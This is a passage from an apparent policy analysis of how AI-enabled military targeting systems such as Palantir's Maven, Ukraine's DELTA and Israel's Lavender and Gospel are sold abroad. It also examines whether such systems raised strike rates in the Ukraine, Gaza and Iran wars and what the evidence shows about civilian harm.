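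Sellers also hid behind intermediaries. In Mexico alone, Graham and colleagues identified ten resellers or brokers, some of which apparently wrote misleading contracts to disguise both Pegasus and its maker. Meanwhile, American investment grew even as American policy moved in the opposite direction. The number of US investors in the data rose in a year from 11 to 31, which was about three times the number in any other country. Lawfare's *Good News* welcomes this increase, arguing that American owners give Washington more control over the industry.

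That argument depends on Washington wanting the control, but its policy loosened during 2025. In August, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement revived a suspended contract with Paragon, another vendor founded in Israel. In October, American investors took control of NSO. In December, the Treasury lifted sanctions on three people linked to Intellexa, whose Predator spyware had been used to target American officials.

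Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process, a series of diplomatic talks on commercial hacking tools, in February 2024. The talks produced a voluntary code of practice in April 2025, which more than twenty states endorsed. Israel did not sign the opening declaration. Signing such a statement may not change much within a country. For example, a Japanese security company formed a partnership with the surveillance vendor Cognyte after Japan had joined an American-led statement against the misuse of spyware.

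Restraint by sellers of surveillance platforms was no more effective. IBM, Microsoft and Google each announced limits on sales of surveillance AI, starting in 2018. Beraja and colleagues reran their analysis on deals made before 2018 and found the same pattern in Chinese deals, so the American companies' limits did not cause it.

Controls on targeting software could work somewhat better than controls on spyware. A spyware firm needs a few dozen skilled people and can re-register in another country within weeks. A targeting vendor's engineers work for years inside the buyer's headquarters and need security clearances, so the vendor would struggle to hide behind a reseller. A blacklist would mainly hurt vendors that rely on American chips or cloud services rather than their own.

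### From police cameras to target lists

Surveillance and targeting platforms are most alike in how suppliers sell and install them, and less alike in the data they use. A safe-city system reads city-owned cameras over ordinary networks, while a targeting platform needs mostly secret sensor data and a link to weapons. A camera company can supply neither, and few armies would give a foreign one access to them. The buyers also differ, since city and regional officials choose many surveillance platforms, but a targeting system needs approval from a defence ministry, which is slower and more suspicious.

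Armies do not automatically gain access to police surveillance systems. Feldstein found that 40 of the 50 largest military spenders used AI surveillance, against 35 of the other 126 countries he studied. But the big spenders are mostly rich, which may explain the difference, and the figures do not show that their armies had access to the systems. China usually runs its security assistance through its police ministry, and the recipients are often police forces too. Greitens warns that where China equips the internal security forces and the United States equips the army, the two forces may become counterweights. A ruler who relies on the police to guard against a coup has reason to keep police data from the army. An army can still gain control of a system by seizing power. Myanmar's civilian government began installing Huawei cameras with face recognition in the capital in December 2020, and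 the army inherited them when it took over weeks later.

The objection about sensors applies to tanks and launchers, but when the target is a person, the useful data are a name, a home address, a face and a list of contacts, all of which population surveillance collects.

Gaza is the test case for the link between surveillance and targeting. Feldstein noted that before the war the Israeli military was already combining face recognition with smartphones and video cameras to monitor Palestinians. In April 2024 the magazine *+972*, citing interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that the Lavender system used mass surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million people to score each of them from 1 to 100 on the likelihood of being a militant. Belonging to a messaging group with a known militant or changing phones often raised the score. The army denied using AI to identify militants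 and called Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence. In August 2025 the *Guardian* and *+972* reported that Israel's signals-intelligence unit had stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's commercial cloud, and that officers had used them to prepare air strikes. Microsoft cut off some of the unit's services the following month, but the *Guardian* reported that the unit had already moved the recordings elsewhere.

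If these accounts are right, a population database can feed a target list, and a commercial supplier can host the data without knowing what they are for. The case is weaker evidence about states that import a police platform, because Israel's military collected the Gaza data itself over decades of control over the territory's phone networks, so no ministry had to hand data over to a rival. The military also had its own programmers to build a model using the data.

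The states closest to repeating it are those fighting insurgents at home. Five of the 11 African countries in the smart-city study (Algeria, Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda) are also on Drone Wars UK's list of states with armed drones. These states have less need for the demanding weapons links of a large war, because an intelligence officer who has a name and an address can telephone a drone crew. The studies of African surveillance describe cameras used to follow protesters and opposition politicians, but none documents a connection to air strikes. A government could make that connection with a few engineers and an agreement between two ministries, neither of which would appear in arms export records.

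## How targeting software is sold to other states

A government's own engineers can connect police records to its strike planning, but most states that want a full targeting platform will have to get it from abroad. There are five ways to do this, which differ in who signs the contract and how much of the supplier's practice comes with the software.

- Direct licence. The buyer's defence ministry signs with the company for a fixed term. Poland bought Maven this way in November 2026.
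- Government-to-government sale. The supplier's government buys the product from the company and sells it on, often with training by its own forces. Many American fighter jets reach foreign air forces this way.
- Alliance purchase. An alliance buys one system for its shared headquarters, as NATO did with Maven in 2025.
- Joint development. Two states work on the same software and each runs its own copy. Ukraine and Germany agreed in November 2026 to try this with DELTA, Ukraine's digital command system.
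- Bundling. The software comes with an order for drones, radars or air defence. The buyer signs no separate contract for it, so outsiders may never learn that the country has it.

### NATO's purchase of Maven

The NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA), which buys the alliance's computer systems, signed a contract with Palantir for Maven on 25 March 2025, six months after NATO set out what it needed. NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) describes this as one of the fastest purchases in the alliance's history. The software went to Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's military operations from its headquarters, SHAPE. NCIA listed targeting among the software's functions, along with planning and combining intelligence.

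NATO's member states agreed to buy from Palantir alone, according to Rozouvan in *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven*. This saved time because they did not hold a competition. A SHAPE representative told Janes that Maven was already "active and proven" in nine NATO nations, but the article does not name them. If the representative meant that nine governments had their own licences, the count of four states with a national system is too low. The phrase could also cover American units working with allies in nine countries, which would leave the count unchanged.

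NATO expected its staff to start using the system within 30 days of the announcement in April 2025, but finishing the installation took fifteen months from the contract. Rozouvan's *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* quotes a post by the project team's director, US Army colonel Arnel David, who wrote that the team added more than 50 applications during 2025. On 22 June 2026 the system reached what NATO calls full technical operational capability. The alliance's security board also cleared it to run on the classified network, which allows staff to use it in real missions as well as exercises.

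NATO's Maven Smart System reached "full technical operational capability" when it met the technical requirements of Allied Command Operations. NATO still had to extend the software to all the subordinate headquarters, according to the Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). In July, RBC-Ukraine reported in *НАТО включає штучний інтелект Palantir для моніторингу російських військ* that the alliance was introducing the system to watch its eastern flank.

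There is less public evidence that NATO staff use Maven to find and rank targets. The German general who commands the Joint Warfare Centre, which runs NATO's large exercises, said his staff had tested it in the exercise Steadfast Deterrence in 2026. He named two uses, writing exercise scripts and generating the simulated enemy's moves, and neither requires nominating a target. The purchase therefore shows that NATO has access to a targeting system and has fielded it at its main headquarters, but it is much weaker evidence of how NATO chooses targets.

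Member states gain access to Maven through the officers they post to NATO, and their own forces may get better orders from a better-informed headquarters. A government that wants Maven at home must arrange that separately. In July 2026, more than a year after NATO signed, the Netherlands was still evaluating the system, according to Kort.news' *NAVO omarmt omstreden AI-systeem van Palantir* (2026). Siebold, Loeve and colleagues (2026) reported in *Europe hunts for Palantir alternatives as militaries seek to limit US dependence* that France had recently stopped using Palantir at its own intelligence service and that other European ministries were looking for ways to depend less on the company. Through NATO, these governments share a system that some of them might not choose for themselves.

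### Poland's own licence

On 27 November 2026, Poland's defence ministry signed a five-year contract worth about $300 million with Palantir's Polish subsidiary, according to Warsaw Business Journal's *Experts criticize Poland's deal with Palantir* (2026). The Polish defence analyst Świerczyński describes the deal as a subscription in *Czar czy czort* (2026). He adds that the army has been trying to build a similar system but could not, within a few years, match a product that Palantir has developed for more than a decade.

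NATO's purchase may have settled Poland's decision to buy from Palantir, but it cannot have started Poland's interest. Polish officers began tests, talks and training with the company in December 2023, according to Altair, a Polish defence publication, and NATO did not set out its own requirement until about September 2024. Poland then signed a memorandum with Palantir in December 2024 and a letter of intent in October 2025. Rzeczpospolita's *Polskie wojsko kupuje amerykański system. MON zdecydował* (2026) reports that compatibility with NATO's systems was a key criterion, and by 2026 that favoured Maven over any rival.

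Poland took three years to go from first tests to a contract. NATO took six months to go from requirement to contract, but its members already knew the product when it set the requirement. A new national buyer will probably take closer to Poland's three years. On that schedule, a state that starts testing in 2027 would sign in 2030 and have little time to field the system before the end of 2031.

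The Polish contract covers the General Staff, the operational and cyber commands, the territorial defence forces and the support inspectorate. Weeks (2026), in *Poland Purchases Palantir's Maven Software*, quotes the ministry as saying that the software will run on the army's closed network and that Palantir will have no access to the data or encryption keys and no remote access to the system. Faisal (2026), in *Poland Signs $300 Million Palantir Deal*, reports that the software can help identify and rank targets, while the commander makes the final decision. There is no evidence yet that Palantir has delivered the software. Under the test for access, Poland stays listed as "via NATO" in the nineteen-state count until delivery is confirmed.

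These terms protect Poland's secrets but do much less to prevent lock-in, the difficulty of changing supplier once training, data and procedures depend on one product. If Poland let the subscription end in 2031, it would keep its data and servers but lose the software that connects them, and its staff would have to learn another system while still defending the border. NATO's version has a similar limit. It can run AI models from different companies, including France's Mistral and America's Meta, so NATO could replace a model fairly easily, but replacing the platform underneath would be much harder.

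### Why states export, and what they add to a sale

A seller can have reasons to encourage that kind of dependence. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) sorted arms suppliers into three types by what they seem to want. Political scientists later applied these types to drone suppliers, and each type would be expected to sell in a different way.

- Power-seeking exporters, which SIPRI calls hegemonic, sell to gain influence over the buyer. They offer training and related equipment on generous terms, and try to prevent uses that would embarrass them or draw them into a war.
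- Profit-seeking exporters, which SIPRI calls industrial, sell to many countries and want a share of each buyer's market. They offer low prices and joint production and worry less about how the buyer behaves.
- Restrictive exporters sell mainly to trusted allies. They need few inducements, because their buyers already cooperate with them.

Exporters have three main commercial tools: bundling, lock-in and low pricing. They bundle related products into a sale, often at a discount. They lock buyers in with long contracts for training, maintenance or production. They also price low, giving up profit now to keep rivals out and gain influence later.

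SIPRI's register lists 294 transfers of military drones between states from 2001 to 2023, and five exporters made 275 of them. The table shows how often each exporter made a related deal with the same buyer at the same time or within three years. Electronic warfare means equipment for jamming or deceiving an enemy's radios and radars.

| Exporter | Drone transfers | Followed by electronic-warfare sale | Followed by joint production or investment | Closest type |
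|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 101 | 30% | 36% | Profit-seeking |
| United States | 82 | 43% | 2% | Restrictive |
| Turkey | 42 | 83% | 38% | Power-seeking |
| China | 39 | 51% | 15% | Power-seeking |
| Iran | 11 | 36% | 36% | Power-seeking, less clearly |

Turkey also sold counter-drone equipment to every country that bought its drones, and signed training agreements after 24 percent of its drone sales. The United States made 38 of its 82 transactions, or 46 percent, with NATO allies. It rarely offered training agreements or joint production, but it sold crewed aircraft after 60 percent of its drone transfers.

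The figures do not show that drone sales caused the later sales. Friendly governments buy many things from one another, and the United States would have sold fighters to NATO allies even if drones had never existed. A drone sale may equally result from a relationship that was already getting closer. The main results held after controlling for earlier defence agreements between the two countries, but the data on those agreements stop in 2010, so every later sale was given the 2010 value. This check is weakest for Turkey, which has the most striking numbers, because its drone exports grew rapidly only after 2010.

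Exporters also fit these types only loosely. Israel is classed as profit-seeking partly because of its joint ventures, but Turkey entered them slightly more often per sale. Differences between sellers were significant in only eight of 35 statistical models that held the buyer's regime type and military budget constant. That is more than the two or so expected by chance, but most of the differences remain unconfirmed. The types are useful for describing how exporters behave, but they are not good evidence of what governments intend.

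Lock-in to Chinese drones did not stop Pakistan from buying Turkish ones. China offered deep discounts on 48 Wing Loong drones in 2018 and set up joint production. Pakistan also had to keep buying Chinese AR-1 missiles for its Chinese CH-4 drones, although many of the missiles failed. It still bought Turkish TB2s in 2021 and the larger Akinci in 2022. An air force can fly two kinds of drone side by side, so adding a supplier cost Pakistan money but did not make its existing drones less useful. The main benefit of a targeting platform is a single picture that everyone shares, and a second platform would split that picture unless someone connected the two. Lock-in should therefore be stronger for targeting software than it was for drones.

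### What each supplier offers abroad

The public record of foreign sales is short, and most of it dates from the past two years.

| Supplier | Product | Foreign buyers | Stage in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palantir (United States) | Maven | NATO, March 2025; Poland, November 2026 | In use at NATO; Poland has signed |
| Ukraine | DELTA | Germany, letter of intent, November 2026 | Trials; final agreement still to come |
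| Israel | Lavender, Gospel | None known | Own use |
| Turkey | No targeting platform established | None known | Exports drones with AI-supported software |
| China | No targeting platform established | None known | Exports drones and police platforms |

Both named foreign buyers of Maven belong to the Western alliance, which fits SIPRI's restrictive type of exporter. Ukraine, which used another Palantir product in 2022, is at least a close partner. But SIPRI's types treat the state as the seller, which is a reasonable simplification for drones because each exporting government had to approve the sales. Palantir is a company with shareholders and has a commercial reason to sell more widely than Washington might like. Its five-year subscription is also a way to lock in buyers, which restrictive exporters are not supposed to need. The American case is probably best described as a profit-seeking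 firm selling within limits that its government sets.

Those limits are getting looser for drones. In March 2026 the US Army opened an online marketplace to foreign buyers, and nine European countries joined at the start. It had 33 participants by 13 October, when eight more governments signed a statement of intent in Washington (Bernstein, 2026, *US Army expands drone marketplace to 33 nations*). Of those eight, Canada, Croatia and Albania are NATO members, while Egypt, Japan, Kuwait, Morocco and Panama are not.

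The marketplace had processed $800 million in transactions by October, but that figure may include orders from American units, so it is no guide to foreign demand. A statement of intent also does not oblige a government to buy anything. The marketplace is useful mainly for comparing speed. Drones can be listed in a catalogue that 33 governments agree to look at within seven months, whereas Maven needs security clearance, connections to the buyer's own data and months of staff training. If Washington offered targeting software on similar terms, the number of countries with access on paper could jump in a single year, while the number using it would rise at something like Poland's pace.

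Among suppliers, Turkey's past behaviour points most clearly towards bundling. Its drone customers already depend on Turkish firms for guided rockets, camera maintenance and frequent updates to AI-supported software that makes the weapons more accurate. That software helps a weapon hit a target that somebody has chosen, so it is not a decision-support system, but Turkish firms could easily add one through the updates. For example, an ordinary upgrade could include a feature that marks and ranks vehicles in drone video, and no new contract would appear.

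Accounts differ on how much control Turkey keeps over the drones it exports. In *The Geopolitics of Drone Exports* (Tank, Funaiole and colleagues, 2025), Pinar Tank says Turkey's exports benefit from lax conditions. Turkish officials have described location trackers and a "kill switch" on exported drones. Both accounts can be true, because the trackers guard against resale and the switch against uses that would harm Turkey's interests, but neither does much to protect civilians in the buyer's country. Tank also puts Turkey's share of the global military drone market at 65 percent. That matches its share of armed drone sales since 2018, but its share of all military drones in SIPRI's register since 2001 is 14 percent.

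China offers financing and pilot training with its cheap drones, and it had sold drones to 19 countries by 2023. Those countries' air forces would be the obvious first customers for a Chinese targeting product, as would the cities that already use Huawei's police platforms.

Israeli sales are the hardest to count. Lavender and Gospel have no known foreign buyer, and Israel has good reason not to export them because they depend on its own intelligence. But Israeli firms often work through local partners, and some of the drones they help to build carry the partner's name. Targeting software sold this way would look like the buyer's own product, and a count of export contracts would miss it.

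Ukraine does not fit any of the three types well, because it is at war and needs its partners more than they need its products. *Countries on waiting list for Ukraine’s Delta battle system* (Allison, 2026) reports that several countries are waiting for DELTA and that the first will get it in 2027, according to Serhii Zahriichuk, chief technology officer of the defence ministry centre that develops it. Under the Delta for Partners scheme, Ukraine would share the source code, which other sellers guard, and send continuous updates, and partners could add their own features. Ukrainian companies will get access first so that the developers can check security before the code goes abroad.

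Germany will apparently be the first country to get access to Ukraine's DELTA system. Its army tried DELTA in October 2026, during exercises with modern drones, according to h.ua's *Україна та Німеччина домовилися про спільний розвиток системи DELTA* (2026). The following month, the two defence ministers signed a letter of intent that would let Germany use, adapt and help develop the system. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Germany will become the first country to receive access to Ukraine’s DELTA* (2026), Germany will get no Ukrainian combat data, and a separate agreement must still settle the practical, technical and legal terms.

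The missing data matter because four years of labelled images and strike reports are part of what makes Ukrainian software attractive. A partner that receives only the program would have to train any AI models on its own, more limited data. The ministry also describes DELTA as a tool for situational awareness, intelligence, planning and managing missions, without mentioning AI, so Germany could use it every day and still not have an AI decision-support system. Zahriichuk expects the first foreign users to test it rather than rely on it in operations. The German letter therefore does not yet add to the count of adopters, but a signed agreement that included the AI functions would.

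### How software carries a supplier's doctrine

Software can change a buyer's targeting doctrine by making one way of working easier than the others. Suppose a small army outside NATO buys a platform with an approval screen. An analyst confirms the target, a legal adviser may add a comment, and any officer at or above a minimum rank can approve the strike. The supplier set that rank at major because it suited its first customer. The army used to require a general's signature on a paper form, but the screen has no place for the form. After a year of exercises, majors are approving strikes, though nobody in the ministry decided that they should.

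How a platform ranks its options has a similar effect. In the example of the mobile launcher, the software put rockets first because they were fastest, and the officer overruled it. If it had ranked them by expected harm to civilians, the drone would have come first and the officer would only have had to agree. Whoever chooses the ranking influences hundreds of later decisions. In a new installation, the supplier's engineer is likely to choose it, having more experience of setting up the system than the buyer's staff.

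Doctrine also spreads through training. Polish officers spent nearly three years testing and training with Palantir before their ministry signed anything, so they learned how the product handles a target before Poland had any rules for using it. An American colonel, from the army whose practice shaped the system, leads NATO's roll-out. Wartime sales can have a stronger influence. In November 2019 the government in Tripoli, which was losing the Libyan civil war, gave Turkey concessions on offshore oil and gas deposits in return for TB2 drones. Turkey also sent pilots, training and jamming equipment, and the Libyan government came to depend on Turkish ideas about how to fight with the drones.

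Buyers can resist this. NATO's 50 added applications suggest that it did not accept the American product unchanged. Maven lets users change their screens and add tools from other companies, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension*. The NATO version also follows the alliance's own standards for attaching secrecy labels to data. Poland's ban on remote access means the supplier's engineers will have to help without seeing live Polish data, which should leave more of the configuration to Polish staff.

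This objection is strong against the idea that a sale automatically exports doctrine, but it does not settle who writes the approval steps. A headquarters could add 50 applications for maps, logistics and exercise scripts and leave the supplied approval process unchanged. NATO is also a poor place to look for imported doctrine, because American and NATO doctrine already use nearly the same six phases. A Polish officer who follows an American workflow in Maven is mostly following steps already in *AJP-3.9*. Imported doctrine would be easier to see in a state whose old procedures were very different, such as one that sends every strike to the capital for approval.

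How targeting software is sold affects how much of it a buyer can change. A partner with DELTA's source code could rewrite any step in the process, provided it had programmers who understood both the code and the law of war. A Maven subscriber can change only what Palantir lets its customers change. A country that receives its targeting software inside a drone's control station would probably be able to change the least, since it did not negotiate for the software and might not employ anyone who could alter it.

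## What recent wars show other militaries

Maven and DELTA attract foreign buyers partly because armies have used them in war. This is an example of the demonstration effect, in which demand for a military tool rises after it appears to succeed in a war. Foreign buyers can't be sure that it did succeed, because they judge the war from outside, using video, official totals and sellers' claims.

The 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh increased foreign demand for loitering munitions, small flying weapons that circle an area until they find a target, then crash into it. Azerbaijan used Israeli models such as the Harop, alongside its Turkish TB2s, to destroy Armenian air defences, and its defence ministry repeatedly released footage of the strikes. In February 2021, three months after the ceasefire, the Harop's maker, Israel Aerospace Industries, announced foreign contracts for loitering munitions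 worth more than $100 million. Later that year India ordered more than a hundred SkyStrikers, another Israeli type that Azerbaijan had flown. Azerbaijan had already used Harops in a four-day clash in 2016, but the 2020 war ended in a clear victory. Some of the contracts must have been under negotiation before the war, so the timing probably exaggerates the war's effect.

Footage cannot show what targeting software contributed, so buyers of the software have to infer its value. When an army uses AI and strikes more targets than armies used to, observers usually conclude that the AI works. They base this mainly on the wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran.

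### Three wars, as reported

Ukraine has the longest record. DELTA gives its forces a shared digital map, and Avengers uses vision models to pick out enemy equipment in video. The Ukrainian defence ministry has said that its forces detect 12,000 enemy targets a week, a figure that Tollast and colleagues cite for Avengers. This total, about 1,700 a day, doesn't show how many detections were false alarms or repeat sightings of the same target. That daily average is lower than the peak of 2,000 successful strikes a day that Ukraine credits to DELTA. If the two figures describe similar periods, Ukrainian crews must find many targets on busy days without a model's help.

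In Gaza, Israel's Gospel system recommends mainly buildings and other sites, while Lavender scores people. *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026), by the civilian-harm monitor Airwars, cites *+972* magazine as reporting that Israel wanted Gospel because in earlier campaigns the air force struck 100 to 200 targets a day and ran out of worthwhile ones. With Gospel, it could keep finding more. By 1 November 2023 Israel had announced 11,000 targets in Gaza, an average of 478 a day by Airwars' calculation.

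*+972* also reported how officers used Lavender early in the war. Its sources said they spent about 20 seconds on each person the system marked, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, although they knew that about one in ten people was marked wrongly. The Israeli military disputes this account. It denies using AI to identify militants and says analysts must check independently that every target meets legal and military rules. It does not dispute that Gospel exists or that it speeds up the work, and its website advertised the pace in 2023. The disagreement is about how carefully people made decisions, so both accounts would encourage a foreign general who mainly wants to produce more targets.

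The war against Iran began on 28 February 2026 with nearly 900 strikes in 12 hours. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Evening Special Report, February 28, 2026* (2026) attributes them to American and Israeli forces together, while The War Zone's *Iran Is Under Attack* attributes them to the US military alone. Both rely on an unnamed American official. The US total for the first 24 hours is firmer, because General Dan Caine, the most senior American officer, put it at more than 1,000 targets, according to the briefing transcript in Iran Watch's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2026).

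### Did AI raise the number of strikes?

US forces used AI in the Iran campaign, as its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said publicly in March. "Used AI" could describe both targets that a model first suggested and targets from files that analysts had compiled years earlier. No government has published how many of the 13,000 American targets were of each kind.

The size of the increase is also in dispute. CSIS calls the first day's total ten times what was possible before Maven. Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* quotes Cooper as saying that the first 24 hours were "nearly double the scale" of the opening strikes on Iraq in 2003. The two comparisons measure different things, since CSIS counted targets and Cooper meant the scale of the attack. Even so, if an American force without Maven managed about half as much in 2003, the software can hardly explain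 a tenfold rise in what American forces could strike.

Rudaw reports that Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that 50 to 100 analysts took six months to prepare a thousand targets in 2003, and that one person did the equivalent for Iran in two weeks. That would cut labour by a factor of 650 to 1,300, far more than the hundred-to-one ratio from the Army's exercises. The claim comes from the seller and leaves out the work of everyone who had collected and labelled the data beforehand.

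Comparing campaigns is a better test because the same militaries have fought several with similar software. The last row uses the total in CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026), and the other rows use figures Airwars collected from military statements.

| Campaign | Targets declared | Period | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-led coalition against Islamic State, from 2014 | Just over 3,000 | First six months | About 17 |
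| Israel in Gaza, 2023 | 11,000 | To 1 November | About 480 |
| Israel in Lebanon, 2024 | 12,500 | About two months | About 200 |
| United States in Yemen, 2025 | More than 1,000 | 52 days | About 20 |
| Israel in Iran, June 2025 | 900 | 12 days | 75 |
| United States in Iran, 2026 | More than 13,000 | 38 days | About 340 |

US Central Command already had Maven during its 2025 Yemen campaign, when it hit targets at about the rate of the early campaign against Islamic State. A year later it struck 17 times as many targets a day in Iran. Israel had Gospel in 2023, yet its daily strike rate in Iran in June 2025 was less than a sixth of its rate in Gaza. Maven improved between 2025 and 2026, and Yemen offered fewer targets than Iran. Still, such large differences between campaigns by the same military suggest that something other than software determines the strike rate.

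Earlier intelligence is the best available explanation for the number of targets struck on the first day. Caine described the opening strikes as the result of "months, and in some cases, years" of planning against that particular set of targets. The Israeli military said it had worked with the Americans "for thousands of hours" on a joint target bank, according to Hvylya's *1,000 Targets in 24 Hours*. The daily numbers also fit a list prepared in advance, because they fell sharply after the first day. WDEF's *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours* gives Central Command's two-day total, which leaves only about 250 targets for the second day. In Israel's campaign in Lebanon, the count fell from 1,600 targets on the first day to 280 on a day later that week.

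The attackers also controlled the air. Caine claimed local air superiority after 57 hours. Israel had already damaged Iran's air defences in June 2025, and the Institute for the Study of War noted that suppressing them seemed to take less effort in the new campaign. On the first day, an Israeli account posted footage of an American Reaper over the city of Shiraz. Reapers are slow and easy to shoot down, so Iran's defences there must have been in poor condition. An army facing working air defences could have the same software and target list but be unable to reach most of the targets.

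Weapons stocks set another limit. The opening wave involved more than 100 aircraft, and the force dropped tens of thousands of munitions in two days. Few buyers of targeting software have enough munitions to last a week at that rate. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *How AI-enabled Targeting Could Intensify Global Arms Competition* reports that the war depleted the US Navy's Tomahawk missiles and that the navy then asked for a 1,200 percent increase in production.

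Approval rules were looser as well. At the same briefing as Caine, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the campaign had "maximum authorities" and "no stupid rules of engagement". If commanders need less evidence or fewer signatures for each strike, the number of strikes rises whatever software they use. But if leaders relax the rules because they trust the software, looser rules may also be part of how AI raises the pace. The public record is not enough to separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the software.

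AI probably contributed most after the opening days. Once the prepared list ran down, staff had to find, check and assign hundreds of further targets every day, which is the work the software speeds up. American forces averaged about 325 targets a day from day three to day 38. In the 2003 invasion, the coalition flew about 28 missions a day against targets that turned up too late for the plan. If even a quarter of the later Iranian targets were new, staff were handling nearly three times that load. The actual share is unknown because Central Command has not said how many of the later strikes came from the original list.

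This evidence fits the view of Jon Lindsay, a former US Navy intelligence officer who studies technology and war. In an article for Georgia Tech (2026), he attributes the American performance to decades of practice in gathering intelligence, coordinating strikes and assessing damage, and thinks only an organisation with that experience could use AI well.

### Striking more is not winning

Tollast and colleagues judge that neither the Iran war nor the war in Gaza can yet count as a strategic victory, despite the record pace of both. Success depends largely on what the attackers wanted. Hegseth listed limited aims, including destroying Iran's missiles and navy, and the strikes achieved a good deal by that standard. American forces had damaged or destroyed more than 155 Iranian vessels by 6 April. But the Institute for the Study of War listed toppling the Islamic Republic among the two allies'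 aims, and the number of targets hit is weak evidence of success in that.

Finding more targets can even work against a commander. Tollast and colleagues cite some evidence from Ukraine that hunting enemy drone crews, which emit signals and are fairly easy to find, can draw reconnaissance away from supply depots whose loss would hurt the enemy more. A system that speeds up the search will find the easy targets fastest. Unless someone ranks targets against the aims of the campaign, a headquarters can wear down the enemy without defeating it.

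Militaries may buy AI targeting systems without proof that such systems win wars, just as governments bought safe-city systems without proof that the cameras reduced crime. The weak evidence that AI won recent wars is therefore more reason to expect disappointed buyers than few sales.

### Evidence on civilian harm

Evidence on whether AI-assisted targeting kills more or fewer civilians is thin because militaries do not disclose which strikes involved AI. The best attempt to get round this, Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026), compares American strikes in Somalia before and after Project Maven's vision models arrived there in December 2017. Shabibi published it with Airwars, which compiles local reports of each strike and grades their reliability. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures.

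| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly harmed civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Deaths tripled, but strikes more than doubled, so most of the rise came from bombing more often. Deaths per strike rose from about 0.4 to about 0.5. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from roughly nine of 64 to a little over thirty of 153, but with so few cases, chance alone could easily produce a gap of that size.

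The counts depend on which reports a researcher accepts. The two periods together give at least 104 deaths in four years, but an older Airwars page, *US Forces in Somalia*, gives a minimum of 91 for the whole campaign since 2007. The older page counts only deaths that the US military confirmed or that rest on reporting Airwars graded as fair, so the new analysis probably includes weaker reports. Much of the data from before 2019 also comes from a different organisation, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism.

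Looser rules are again a rival explanation. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. General Donald Bolduc, then head of US special operations in Africa, told The Intercept (2020) that the burden of proof for choosing a target changed dramatically. Authority to approve strikes also moved down the chain of command. The rules changed nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period includes some strikes under the new rules, which makes the comparison harder to interpret in either direction.

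Shabibi finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, but he does not claim that it caused the increase. Palantir responded that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but it offered no figures. According to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, early Maven models detected objects with less than 30 percent accuracy in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, and sometimes less than 10 percent.

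A correct detection can also lead to the wrong people being killed. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor, Barakat, told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. Both friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim that civilians had been harmed. If his account is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but people misjudged who was inside.

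The worst known case in the Iran war raises a similar problem. On the first day, an American cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' primary school in Minab, next to an Iranian naval base. Estimates of the death toll range from more than 150 to about 175, and most of the dead were children. According to Klare, Central Command's preliminary finding was that American intelligence maps still showed the building as part of the base, long after it had become a school. Officials told the *New York Times* that the cause was probably "human error in wartime" rather than new technology.

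The finding of human error does not rule out a role for the software. Klare also says the school was on an AI-generated target list that people had not adequately supervised. Old maps can mislead human planners as well as programs, and American bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 because of an intelligence mistake made without an AI targeting system. But with such a system, a headquarters can act on many more outdated entries in a day. At a thousand targets a day, nobody has much time to consider whether a building has changed since someone last looked at it.

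The opposite argument is that software should reduce harm by using more information about each target, which in theory allows surer identification, a better choice of weapon and a more accurate estimate of who is nearby. Minab gives this argument some support, because a program that compared every old entry with recent satellite images could have flagged the building for a second look. Tollast and colleagues note that developers can build tools for protecting civilians into targeting software, but it is unclear when, or whether, militaries use them. The Pentagon was also cutting its civilian protection offices.

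The disagreement is mainly about how a military uses the time it saves. A military that keeps its number of strikes constant and spends the time on checks should harm fewer civilians. Using the time to strike more could harm more people even if each strike became somewhat safer, and American forces did strike more in Somalia and Iran.

Israel's recent campaigns suggest that civilian deaths depend more on the rules of engagement and the place than on the software. Airwars documented more than 6,000 civilians likely killed in the first month in Gaza, or roughly one for every two targets Israel had announced by 1 November. On the first day of the 2024 escalation in Lebanon, Airwars documented at least 271, about one for every six targets. Both counts are incomplete and the periods differ, but the same military, presumably with much the same tools, produced very different results. Lindsay thinks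 lax Israeli rules of engagement probably explain more of the deaths in Gaza than automation bias does.

### What other militaries took from it

Senior officers mostly describe the lesson as a number of targets per day. Tollast and colleagues quote an unnamed European general who wants to identify 3,000 a day, nearly nine times the American average in Iran. In February 2026 Colonel Jeffrey Pickler, a US Army commander in Europe, expected to process more than 1,500 a day in a European war, which he called "beyond the human scope" without AI and automation. Army Times published his estimate in *US Army leaders say future European fight could mean 1500 targets daily* (2026) two weeks before the first strikes on Iran, so that war cannot have inspired it. The Iran war may have persuaded governments to fund ambitions that planners already had from watching Ukraine and preparing to fight Russia.

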